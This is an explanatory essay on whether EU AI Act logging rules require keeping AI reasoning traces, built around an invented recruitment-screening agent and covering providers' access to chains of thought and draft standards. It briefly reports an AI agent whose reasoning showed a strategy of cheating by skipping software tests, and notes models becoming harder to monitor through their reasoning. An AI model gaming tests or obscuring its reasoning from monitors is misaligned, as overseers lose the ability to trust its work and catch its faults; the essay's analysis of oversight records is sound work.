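# Logging Duties for AI Systems and Whether They Cover Reasoning Traces

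## Reasoning traces, logs and who holds them

Many AI systems generate intermediate text, which developers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. Lawmakers have begun to require that certain AI systems record events automatically while they run. The most prominent such rule is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. These requirements raise the question of whether anyone must keep a system's reasoning traces in case it causes harm.

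Reasoning traces can be useful to investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an evaluation of one of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a database). The agent's chain of thought revealed a strategy of cheating by skipping the tests on a piece of software. The paper adds that public databases of AI incidents usually lack chains of thought, because companies contribute to them voluntarily and a chain of thought can contain sensitive information.

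### What a reasoning trace is

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. Before answering, a reasoning model generates working text, called a reasoning trace, in which it breaks down the request and tries out approaches. It then generates the answer with the trace as part of its input. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* (June 2026 version) gives the trace's length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. Recent models also generate reasoning between tool calls, so the trace may not be a single block before the answer.

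Customers have some choice over whether a trace is produced. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they can switch reasoning off on the current models GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

An invented example shows how much reasoning text one system can generate. A software vendor sells an employer a recruitment-screening agent, which runs on a language model that the vendor buys from a model company. The agent screens 1,000 job applications a day. It calls the model 10 times per application, for instance to extract facts from the CV, compare them with the job description and score the candidate. Each call generates 2,000 reasoning tokens, which makes 20,000 per application and 20 million a day. By the usual rule of thumb for English, a token is about four characters or three quarters of a word, so a day's reasoning comes to about 80 megabytes, or 15 million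 words. Storing that much text costs little, but one person would need more than 1,000 hours to read it.

The design resembles real screening systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), written jointly with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes pipelines that parse CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, after which a human recruiter makes the final decision.

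For a single applicant the agent leaves several kinds of record, and only one of them is a reasoning trace.

| Record | How it arises | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | People or other programs supply it before the model runs | The CV, the job description and the vendor's standing instructions |
| Reasoning trace | The model generates it on the way to an answer or action | A note that the CV has a two-year gap and that the dates need checking before scoring |
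| Tool-call record | The agent's software notes a request to another program and the result | A query to the employer's applicant database, with the entry that came back |
| Output | The model generates it for the user or for the next program | A score of 62 out of 100 and a recommendation against an interview |
| After-the-fact explanation | A person or a model writes it later, in reply to a question | A letter giving the applicant reasons for the rejection |

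A later explanation is different from a trace, though the two are easily confused. If the vendor asks the same model a week later why the applicant scored 62, the model generates a new output from a new input, and it can produce a plausible account even if that input contains none of the original reasoning. A trace at least dates from the decision. How far it reflects what actually determined the score is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

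Progress notes and messages between agents sharing a task also fall outside the definition, because they are outputs meant for a reader or another program. OpenAI's models write progress notes during long tasks, and OpenAI recommends that developers label them "commentary" to distinguish them from the final answer. A vendor that runs the agents in its own software can log both the notes and the messages like any other output.

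### What a business customer receives

OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' software calls its models, does not return the raw reasoning trace. Each response includes a count of the reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. In the sample record in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a customer would pay for all 1,186 but could read only 162. If a model hits its token limit while it is still reasoning, the response has the status "incomplete" and may contain no visible text. In that case, the customer can log little more than the input and a token count.

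OpenAI provides a summary of the model's reasoning only if the customer requests one, and for its latest models it may first require the customer to verify their organisation. In the guide's example, a request for the capital of France, the summary runs to several first-person sentences and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm. Such a summary gives some idea of how the model arrived at its answer, but the customer cannot check it against the original reasoning.

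The encrypted form lets an agent reuse its earlier reasoning when OpenAI has not stored it. Agents do better after a tool call when they have that reasoning, so OpenAI advises customers to pass the reasoning items back with the tool's result. Customers can normally do this by citing the previous response's identifier, but not if they have told OpenAI not to store their responses or have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the model company does not store prompts and outputs after processing, subject to exceptions. These customers can have OpenAI return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form and send them back with the next request. A vendor on such an arrangement may therefore have every trace on its own servers but be unable to read any of them.

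OpenAI's guide also describes reasoning tokens as "discarded" between the steps of a conversation, meaning that the model no longer has them at the next step. They may still be on OpenAI's servers, depending on the company's deletion periods. The description is also partly out of date, because some newer models can keep using earlier reasoning. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, documents a setting that lets GPT-5.6 and newer models use reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI lists persisted reasoning among the features that GPT-6 supports.

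Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has much the same arrangement. A response from Claude can contain a "thinking block", and Anthropic tells developers that the block's text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Each block also has a signature field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer passes back unchanged in later turns. A display setting controls whether the summary appears. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* states that Claude Mythos Preview omits the summary by default, so a customer has to ask for it.

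Because of defaults like these, a company can believe it is logging everything when it is not. The blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes a developer who opened the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had saved to disk. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found a 600-character signature and no text. The post adds that Anthropic holds the decryption key and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full output. This is one developer's reading of the documentation, but it suggests that a large customer may be able to obtain by contract the reasoning that the standard product withholds. Without such an agreement, a stored signature helps an investigator only if Anthropic decrypts it.

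Access has also narrowed over time. Amazon's cloud business AWS resells Claude, and its *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. A vendor that moved its screening agent from the older model to a newer one would have gone from logging raw traces to logging summaries. Buying through AWS does not avoid this limit, because AWS also returns the full thinking only in encrypted form, according to its *Thinking encryption*, which covers its European cloud as well.

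These limits qualify some of the proposals for logging agents. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose a signed record of everything a programming agent did to produce a change in a company's code. Their session log has separate entries for the prompt, the chain of thought, the tool call and the reply. They write that a modern harness (the software that runs an agent around its model) records the full run, including the chain of thought. Their sample log names a Claude model, but on Anthropic's account of its own product, this claim cannot be quite right for Claude, because the chain-of-thought entry would contain either a summary or nothing.

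A vendor that buys model access from another company can check what reasoning it receives by turning on every reasoning setting the API offers, sending a request and seeing which fields come back as readable text.

### Open-weight models

A vendor that runs an open-weight model itself, however, has all the text the model generates. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. OpenAI has released one called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the model writes its reasoning to a channel labelled "analysis" and its answer to one labelled "final". It also tells developers to drop the analysis text from the model's input once the model has given a final answer. Developers can still log the text before dropping it. OpenAI adds that its hosted models will not offer the raw text for now.

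Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company can also end up holding its reasoning. Fireworks AI returns the reasoning in a separate field. For models that reason between tool calls, it requires customers to send that field back with later requests, so the customer's software must keep the text at least until the task ends.

A tool can receive a reasoning trace without keeping it, however. In a proposed change to an open-source agent tool, the developer teknium1 noted that the tool received reasoning from DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot models as plain text and from OpenAI's models as encrypted blocks. It saved neither to its session database, so both were lost when a session reloaded. The change added two columns to the database to store them. One tool is weak evidence of common practice, but the case shows that a readable trace can be lost without anyone deciding to delete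 it.

The recruitment vendor's choice of model largely determines what it can log. With an open-weight model, it can keep all 20 million tokens a day as readable text. If it uses a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic on standard terms, it can keep encrypted copies and, if it asks for them, summaries. Readers may also learn less from the raw text than they once did. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

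### Provider, deployer and log

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions come from Article 3 and appear alongside the logging rule in *Article 12*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built the agent for its own hiring would be both.

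The model company has a third role under the Act, as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can be used for many tasks and that others build systems on. This role carries duties separate from the vendor's. Punzi and colleagues explain that when a company integrates someone else's model into a high-risk system, that company, which the Act calls the downstream provider, is responsible for the finished system's compliance. They single out the flow of technical information from the model company as a weak point, because the downstream provider needs that information to show that it complies. Reasoning traces clearly illustrate the problem, since the vendor is responsible for the system's logging but only the model company has a readable copy of the raw trace. How Article 12 applies to this situation is a separate legal question.

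The Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws such as those on medical devices, if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also qualify under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 4(a) of that list covers recruitment, including systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which closely matches the example. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are excepted. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment, and under recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, national authorities should be able to request that document. The example assumes that the vendor cannot rely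 on the exception.

The Act's working description of a log is in Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. A log is therefore a record of events that the system makes automatically while it runs, so a recruiter's handwritten note on a candidate does not count. From here on, "trace log" means a stored record of reasoning traces together with the inputs, tool calls and outputs they belong to. The central difficulty in applying Article 12 is deciding whether a passage of reasoning counts as an event.

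### When the duties begin

As of October 2026, Article 12 does not yet apply to anyone. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems. The European Union postponed it in an amending regulation that was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems that are high-risk because of Annex I have until 2 August 2028. Recital 40 explains that the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were all late.

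The postponement covers only part of Chapter III, the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 1(40) of the amending regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3, except Article 6(5), under which the European Commission issues guidelines on classification. Section 1 sets out which systems are high-risk. Section 2 contains the requirements for the systems themselves, including Article 12. Section 3 contains the duties of providers and deployers, including the duty to keep the logs a system has produced. The article does not postpone Sections 4 and 5, which deal mainly with assessment bodies, standards, conformity assessment and registration.

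The postponement also doesn't cover Chapter IX, which contains the duties to monitor systems after their sale and to report serious incidents. On a literal reading, those duties have kept their earlier date. But they concern high-risk systems, and no operative rule makes the recruitment agent high-risk until Section 1 applies, so they probably have no practical effect on the vendor before December 2027.

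Under the revised Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, the date the first unit went on the market also counts for every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

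If the vendor first sells its agent in, say, June 2027 and never alters it, Article 12 may never apply to that product when private employers use it. But an agent built on another company's model seldom stays unaltered for long. OpenAI, for example, already publishes instructions for moving from GPT-6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 specifies whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in the system's design, so a vendor that expects to change models after December 2027 would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

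## Deciding whether Article 12 requires reasoning traces to be logged

Article 12 is short and general and does not mention reasoning traces, so whether it covers them depends on interpretation. On a broad reading, a high-risk system must be able to log the reasoning text itself. On a narrow reading, it must log what it did but can leave out the reasoning. A middle reading requires the log to show that reasoning took place, and lets the provider keep the text only in defined cases.

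### Whether Article 12 applies at all

These readings matter only for high-risk systems. The exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which an agent that scores candidates almost certainly does. An agent that only converted CVs to a common format might qualify for the exception. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026.

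The system must also be on the market or in service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, so the vendor need not keep Article 12 logs of its laboratory tests. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a pilot in which the agent screens an employer's actual applicants. Kainan and Hershman read the Act's logging and oversight duties as applying to a high-risk system while it is operating. On that view, if the vendor used a programming agent to write its recruitment software, Article 12 would not cover the programming agent's reasoning.

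Article 16(a) makes the vendor, as the provider, responsible for compliance, so it has to build the logging function before it sells the agent, even though the first relevant logs will come from real use.

### What the text requires

Paragraph 1 of Article 12 requires systems to "technically allow" automatic logging. Paragraph 2 gives the reason, "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and names three uses that the recorded events must serve. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of the logs, but only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a camera feed against a database.

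Paragraph 2(a) requires the log to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. A risk here means potential harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. In recruitment, the obvious risk is discrimination. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, if the vendor's software switches to a different model whenever the usual one is unavailable, the log should show which model scored each applicant.

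Point (b) concerns post-market monitoring, the provider's duty under Article 72 to collect data on how a system performs after it is sold. The vendor would want to know how often the agent fails to finish an application and how often recruiters overrule it. Point (c) concerns the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). The employer must monitor the agent according to the vendor's instructions for use, so it needs records its staff can understand, such as an alert that the agent could not open a CV.

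An ordinary log of inputs, scores, tool calls, model versions and errors would serve most of these uses. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) examined the provisions behind all three points and found that none requires a record of how a system's components contributed to a particular output. In Mahale's view, a provider could log enough for these uses and still be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a contested decision.

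### The case for logging the reasoning

The Act does not define "event", which leaves room for a broad reading. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) meant to accompany the Act, defines an event as a change of state of any type or a change in a particular set of circumstances. A model changes state in this sense when it begins or finishes a block of reasoning. The definition also includes an expected change that fails to occur, so it would cover a model that should have reasoned before scoring an applicant but did not.

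The traceability requirement also supports the broad reading. The same draft explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. An agent meant to compare skills with a job description arguably leaves that purpose if it speculates about applicants' family plans, and the speculation may appear only in the reasoning. Recital 71, which Punzi and colleagues quote in their discussion of recruitment systems, also calls for "comprehensible information" on how high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Recitals explain a law's aims without creating duties, so this one can support the broad reading but cannot establish it.

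The most persuasive argument concerns risks that no other record reveals. Suppose an applicant has a two-year gap in her CV, and the agent's reasoning includes a guess that she was raising a child and will want shorter hours. The agent gives her a score of 62. Her CV, the tool calls and the score all look unremarkable. If many applicants have such gaps, the vendor can find the problem by comparing their scores with those of similar applicants without gaps. For a rarer trait, such as belonging to a small religious community, there may never be enough applicants to compare. The reasoning would then be the only record from which anyone could identify the risk, and point (a) requires the log to support identifying risks.

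This argument depends on traces being faithful. If a trace can leave out what determined the score, a log of innocent-looking reasoning could also falsely reassure the vendor. But the log doesn't have to reveal every case of discrimination to be relevant for identifying some.

### The case against

The words "technically allow" give the narrow reading little support. They describe a capability, so a vendor might argue that it complies if the employer can switch the log on. But Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs that a system automatically generates, and those duties would have nothing to apply to if systems never generated any. The argument also concerns only whether the logging function must be running, not what it must be able to record.

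A second objection is that reasoning is content, not an event. On this view, the log should show that the model received a scoring request at 10:14 and returned 62, and the 2,000 tokens in between are no more an event than the text of the CV is. The objection has some merit, but log entries normally have content too. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European version of an international draft standard on AI logging, lists a timestamp, a source, an event code and a "payload" (the recorded data) among the components of a log entry. Its examples of a payload include input features and output values. If the payload can hold an output, it can also hold reasoning. The objection shows only that a system can record an event without recording the reasoning behind it.

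Mahale also searched the Act's documentation and record-keeping provisions for high-risk systems and did not find the words "reasoning", "agent", "agentic" or "orchestration". This is only weak evidence that Article 12 does not require reasoning traces to be logged, because the article does not mention tool calls or model versions either, and few people would leave those out of an agent's log. The legislature was writing for all kinds of AI systems and described logs by their purpose.

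Paragraph 3 provides a better argument against requiring reasoning traces. Where the legislature wanted particular contents in a log, it listed them. Logs for remote biometric identification must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The legislature wrote no such list for recruitment or any other use. Paragraph 2 may require more than the biometric list, but that list includes nothing about how the system arrived at a match. It would be odd if the general words of paragraph 2 required every recruitment agent to record its internal working when the detailed list for biometric identification does not.

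Early attempts to put Article 12 into practice also leave reasoning out. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps, treats six log fields as mandatory: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. This is the framework's own interpretation, since Article 12 doesn't list required fields for most systems. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing calls to language models, partly to comply with Article 12. The company's developers can use it to inspect inputs, outputs, response times, token use and costs. The paper concludes that the company can now record events relevant to identifying risks and to post-market monitoring. These examples show how some practitioners interpret the law, but no authority has endorsed their interpretations.

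### Whether a system must produce readable reasoning

Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events, but it does not require any particular kind of event to occur. A scoring program that multiplies years of experience by a weight generates no reasoning text and can still comply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that, more generally, the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and oversight and leaves the architecture to the provider.

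Articles 13 and 14 come closer than Article 12 to requiring reasoning traces. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. A vendor could use reasoning traces to meet either requirement, but it could also use a plain breakdown of the score, a list of the job criteria the applicant did not meet, or a clear statement of the agent's known limits.

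The broad reading is harder to defend because the law doesn't require systems to produce reasoning. A vendor that used an open-weight model would have to log 20 million reasoning tokens a day, while a competitor that switched reasoning off would have none to log. The law would give vendors a reason to choose systems that are harder to inspect. The broad reading could still be right, because a law can require companies to keep a record if it exists without requiring them to create it. But a legislature that considered reasoning essential to traceability would probably have addressed whether systems must produce it.

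### What the technical standards add

EU product laws leave much of the detail to harmonised standards. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A provider might therefore expect a standard to specify what its logs must contain.

Mahale looked for them in M/613, the Commission's formal request for the standards. The Commission adopted the current version in June 2025, replacing one it had drafted before the Act's text was final. The logging specification is 32 words long. It requires CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC to write specifications that cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", but it lists no log contents of its own, so it gives vendors no detail beyond the Act. Mahale notes that several other parts of M/613 use the same formula,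 so this brevity is not unusual. Still, no binding text obliges the standards bodies to deal with reasoning traces, although they remain free to do so.

Two standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and describes how to log AI systems in general, while prEN 18229-1 is European and written for Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one maps it to the Act. Because prEN 18229-1 incorporates ISO/IEC 24970 by reference, a vendor that follows the European standard will also have to follow at least parts of the international one.

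Neither standard was final when last reported. Voting on ISO/IEC's draft closed in February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. CEN put prEN 18229-1 out for enquiry on 28 May 2026. The enquiry ran until 20 August, according to Mahale, and the draft's catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted an exceptional measure that lets them skip the formal vote on AI standards after a positive enquiry. If they use it here, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so an objection that the draft neglects reasoning might not affect the first edition.

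The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard gives vendors the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the law. If CEN keeps to its date, the Commission will have about six months for that review before Article 12 begins to apply to the recruitment agent. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that the first AI Act standard the Commission cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. That standard gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, which does not concern the content of logs.

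Outsiders have had limited insight into the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission in November. However, free previews from sellers of standards give some idea of both drafts.

The preview of prEN 18229-1 lists examples of events, including changes in inputs, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. The draft requires providers to set the level of traceability by examining the hazardous situations they have identified, with further requirements if, for instance, the harm would be irreversible. The table of contents, which the German standards body DIN also published in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups the events to log largely by the three points of Article 12(2). Neither the preview nor the headings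 mention reasoning. The preview ends before the clauses that specify the events, so the full draft may be more explicit.

The preview of ISO/IEC 24970 gives more support to the broad reading. It lists decisions, annotations with "interpretive context" and communication between a system and its components among the things a log can record. A reasoning trace could fit under any of these. But in standards, "can" expresses only a possibility. The draft's requirements concern the method for choosing what to log. The provider must use risk to decide which events to log, and its technical documentation must, as applicable, explain and justify the criteria. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the clause on what a log must contain. The summary mentions error codes and messages, the steps taken after an error, timestamps, component identifiers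 and, where privacy permits, user IDs, but not reasoning.

The duty to justify may matter more to the vendor than any list. If the vendor leaves reasoning out of its logs, it should be able to explain why its other records are enough to identify the risks it has found. The vendor may have to revise that explanation later. The ISO/IEC draft notes that developers often learn what they need to log only once a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

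### Logging the event and keeping the text selectively

The middle reading treats the act of reasoning as the event. For each call, the system logs the time, the model version, the number of reasoning tokens, and either a pointer to the text or a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and anyone who has the text can recompute it later to check whether the text has been altered. *Traccia* (2026), a governance platform for AI systems, already stores hashes of inputs and outputs for this purpose. The vendor could do the same for reasoning and keep the text itself only when a defined trigger occurs.

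The vendor could start with the triggers listed in CEN's preview of ISO/IEC 24970, which include software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, signs of unwanted bias, model drift and human oversight. It could add complaints and cases where a recruiter overrules the score. With a common type of hash that takes up 32 bytes, hashes for the agent's 10,000 daily model calls would come to 320 kilobytes, compared with 80 megabytes for the full text. If triggers affected 5% of applications, the vendor would keep the reasoning for 50 applicants a day and delete it for the other 950. The storage saved is trivial, so the main benefit is that the vendor holds much less text about job applicants.

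The approach fails if the trigger comes after the trace has been deleted. An applicant may complain three months after a rejection, and nobody can recover a deleted trace from its hash. The vendor therefore has to keep all the text for an initial period and delete the untriggered part afterwards. Mahale's proposed specification for trace logs similarly accepts a hash only if the content remains retrievable for the retention period. Some triggers also depend on what the reasoning contains, such as the guess about childcare. To catch those, the vendor needs software that checks each trace before deletion, which will miss some cases.

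Another possible objection to selective storage is that *ComplianceAtlas* counts relying only on sampled logs as a compliance gap. This objection is weaker under the middle reading, because every call still creates an automatic entry and only the text is stored selectively.

This reading of Article 12 is only half convincing. There is a good argument for logging that reasoning took place. If the average trace shrank from 2,000 tokens to 200 after a model update, the vendor would need to know, and a token count would be enough to show it. But whether the vendor must also keep the text depends on whether one of the three uses in paragraph 2 requires it. Hashes, pointers and triggers are a sensible way to design a log while the law is uncertain, but Article 12 doesn't mention them, and a vendor should not present them as requirements of the Act.

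### Logs "under their control"

Article 12 governs what a system can record. Article 19(1) requires providers to keep the resulting logs, usually for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company that runs the log store and decides when to delete entries clearly has control. It is less clear whether a vendor controls text stored on a supplier's servers if the supplier must hand it over on request.

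With a hosted model, the clause can leave nobody responsible for the raw trace. The model company only supplies the model and is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, so neither article obliges it to keep its readable copy. The vendor has the duty but cannot read the text. Mahale observes that when a pipeline spans several external services, there may be no single company that holds the whole trace. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related problem in multi-agent systems, where no single log captures the complete decision.

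| Arrangement | What the vendor or employer holds | Effect of the control clause |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs an open-weight model | The readable raw trace | The vendor controls any trace it logs |
| The vendor uses a hosted model and requests summaries | A summary and often an encrypted copy | The vendor controls what it stores, but the readable raw text stays outside its duty |
| The vendor uses a hosted model without summaries | A token count and perhaps an encrypted copy | The vendor could at most have to keep data it cannot read |
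| The employer runs the whole agent on its own servers | Whatever the vendor designed the agent to log | The employer controls the logs and has the duty under Article 26(6) |

The clause does not appear in Article 12 itself, which limits its use as an excuse. If one of the uses in paragraph 2 requires the reasoning, a vendor cannot defend its product by pointing out that the supplier keeps the text, because the product would still lack a capability that the Act requires. The vendor would have to choose a model that returns readable reasoning or negotiate access. Article 25(4) gives it some leverage, because a high-risk provider and its component suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

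On the broad reading, readable traces that an agent stores automatically are part of its Article 12 log, even if the vendor chose to log them voluntarily. The vendor then has to keep them for the minimum period, and authorities may be able to request them. On the narrow reading, they are extra data that the vendor may delete sooner. The vendor would have a better argument for deleting them early if it stored them separately and documented why the main log was sufficient without them.

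### What a log of the system alone leaves out

Even a complete set of raw traces would not show what the people around the agent did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, criticizes current logging mainly for this omission. Typical logs cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from the way people and AI systems work together, such as when nobody knows who is responsible for a decision or when a review is only nominal. It proposes that logs also record transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual roles, oversight checkpoints, attempts to correct misunderstandings, what the parties relied on and who was responsible for the final decision.

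The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. The recruitment agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose it gives an applicant a score of 62, and the recruiter rejects her four seconds later without opening her CV. The agent's reasoning may be complete, faithful and sensible, but only a record of what the recruiter opened, and when, would show that nobody exercised any oversight.

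Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, reaches a compatible conclusion through a different argument. To establish whether a person could have intervened, an investigator has to know who had the authority to do so and how much time they had. A bare list of actions shows neither, and reasoning text normally wouldn't either. Janssen accepts that such a list may satisfy part of the recording duty, but finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, on human oversight. The argument has not yet been tested empirically. Janssen has designed a test in which three expert panels would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record.

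The ICML paper goes further and calls system-level logs insufficient for compliance with Article 12. That claim is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, which requires the identification of the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* logs use by customer organisation and could not identify individual reviewers, but this would not breach paragraph 3 outside remote biometric identification. The ICML paper is more convincing as advice on what to log. The employer cannot properly monitor the agent under point (c) if it does not know whether its recruiters read the files. A vendor with limited resources may also learn more from recording recruiters' actions than from storing every trace.

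### Applying the readings to the recruitment agent

For a single applicant, the readings lead to quite different logs.

| Reading | What the vendor logs for this applicant | If the model company withholds the raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | All ten reasoning traces, with the inputs, tool calls, model version, errors, score and recruiter's decision | The vendor needs contractual access or another model, because a summary may omit the relevant passage |
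| Narrow | The same records without the reasoning | The vendor can log everything it needs |
| Middle | The narrow log, plus a time, token count and hash or pointer for each trace, and the text if a trigger occurs | The vendor can hash the summary or the encrypted copy, but needs the supplier's help to keep readable raw text |

The text best supports the narrow reading, with one qualification. Article 12 describes what a log must be useful for, and these uses mostly concern the system's overall risks and performance. It doesn't specify what a recruitment system's log must contain. In most cases, the vendor and the employer could use the records in the narrow log to identify risks and monitor the agent.

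The qualification comes from point (a). If the vendor's own risk assessment identifies a risk that only the reasoning can reveal, such as inferences about a trait too rare for statistical comparison, a log with no record of those inferences would probably fall short. The vendor would not necessarily have to store the full text. It could check each trace and log the result, for example that the reasoning referred to an applicant's religion. But it can do this only if it or its supplier has access to readable reasoning, and the log entry would be more useful if the passage that prompted it were still available.

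No court has yet applied Article 12 to a deployed system, and the finished standards may change which reading is better supported. A vendor designing its agent before December 2027 would be prudent to build in the ability to record reasoning wherever its model returns it, even if it leaves recording off for most applications. The vendor should also write down which risks it considered and why its other records are enough to identify them, since the ISO/IEC draft would require that justification under either reading.

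## Checking which other rules call for traces to be kept

A company that builds or uses an AI agent may also need to consider rules on model safety, corporate compliance, finance and public records. Most of these rules bind someone other than the recruitment vendor. For each rule, a company needs to know whom it binds, whether its wording covers reasoning traces, and whether it creates a legal duty to keep records or only an incentive.

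### EU duties of model companies

When a vendor uses a hosted model, usually only the model's provider can read the raw trace, so the provider's duties matter. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* sets out a way to meet both duties. The documents describe the model, including how the provider trained it and what tasks it suits. A provider that follows the chapter keeps them for ten years after releasing the model, but keeping them does not require storing traces from customers' use.

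Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another part of the Code, sets out detailed commitments for doing this. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, so it doesn't bind the recruitment vendor.

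The Code is optional. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. A model company that hasn't signed the Code therefore still has to document serious incidents, but it hasn't committed to doing so in the way the Code sets out.

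Three of the chapter's measures mention chains of thought. Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after its release, lists hidden chains of thought among the things a signatory might monitor. It also commits signatories to give independent evaluators access to the model's chains of thought, if available, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. Measure 5.1's examples of safety measures include filtering out training data that might make reasoning traces unfaithful. Measure 7.5 requires a signatory's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to cover material changes in risk. One example is a chain of thought that has become less legible to people, which is close to OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning.

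A model company could meet all three measures without storing customers' traces. It can monitor reasoning as the model generates it and then delete the text, and evaluators can generate fresh traces in their own tests. Measure 7.3 is closer to a commitment to store traces, but only for the company's own evaluations. The company's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk. A trajectory is a record of the steps an agent took in a task, and it often includes reasoning, although the measure doesn't require it to.

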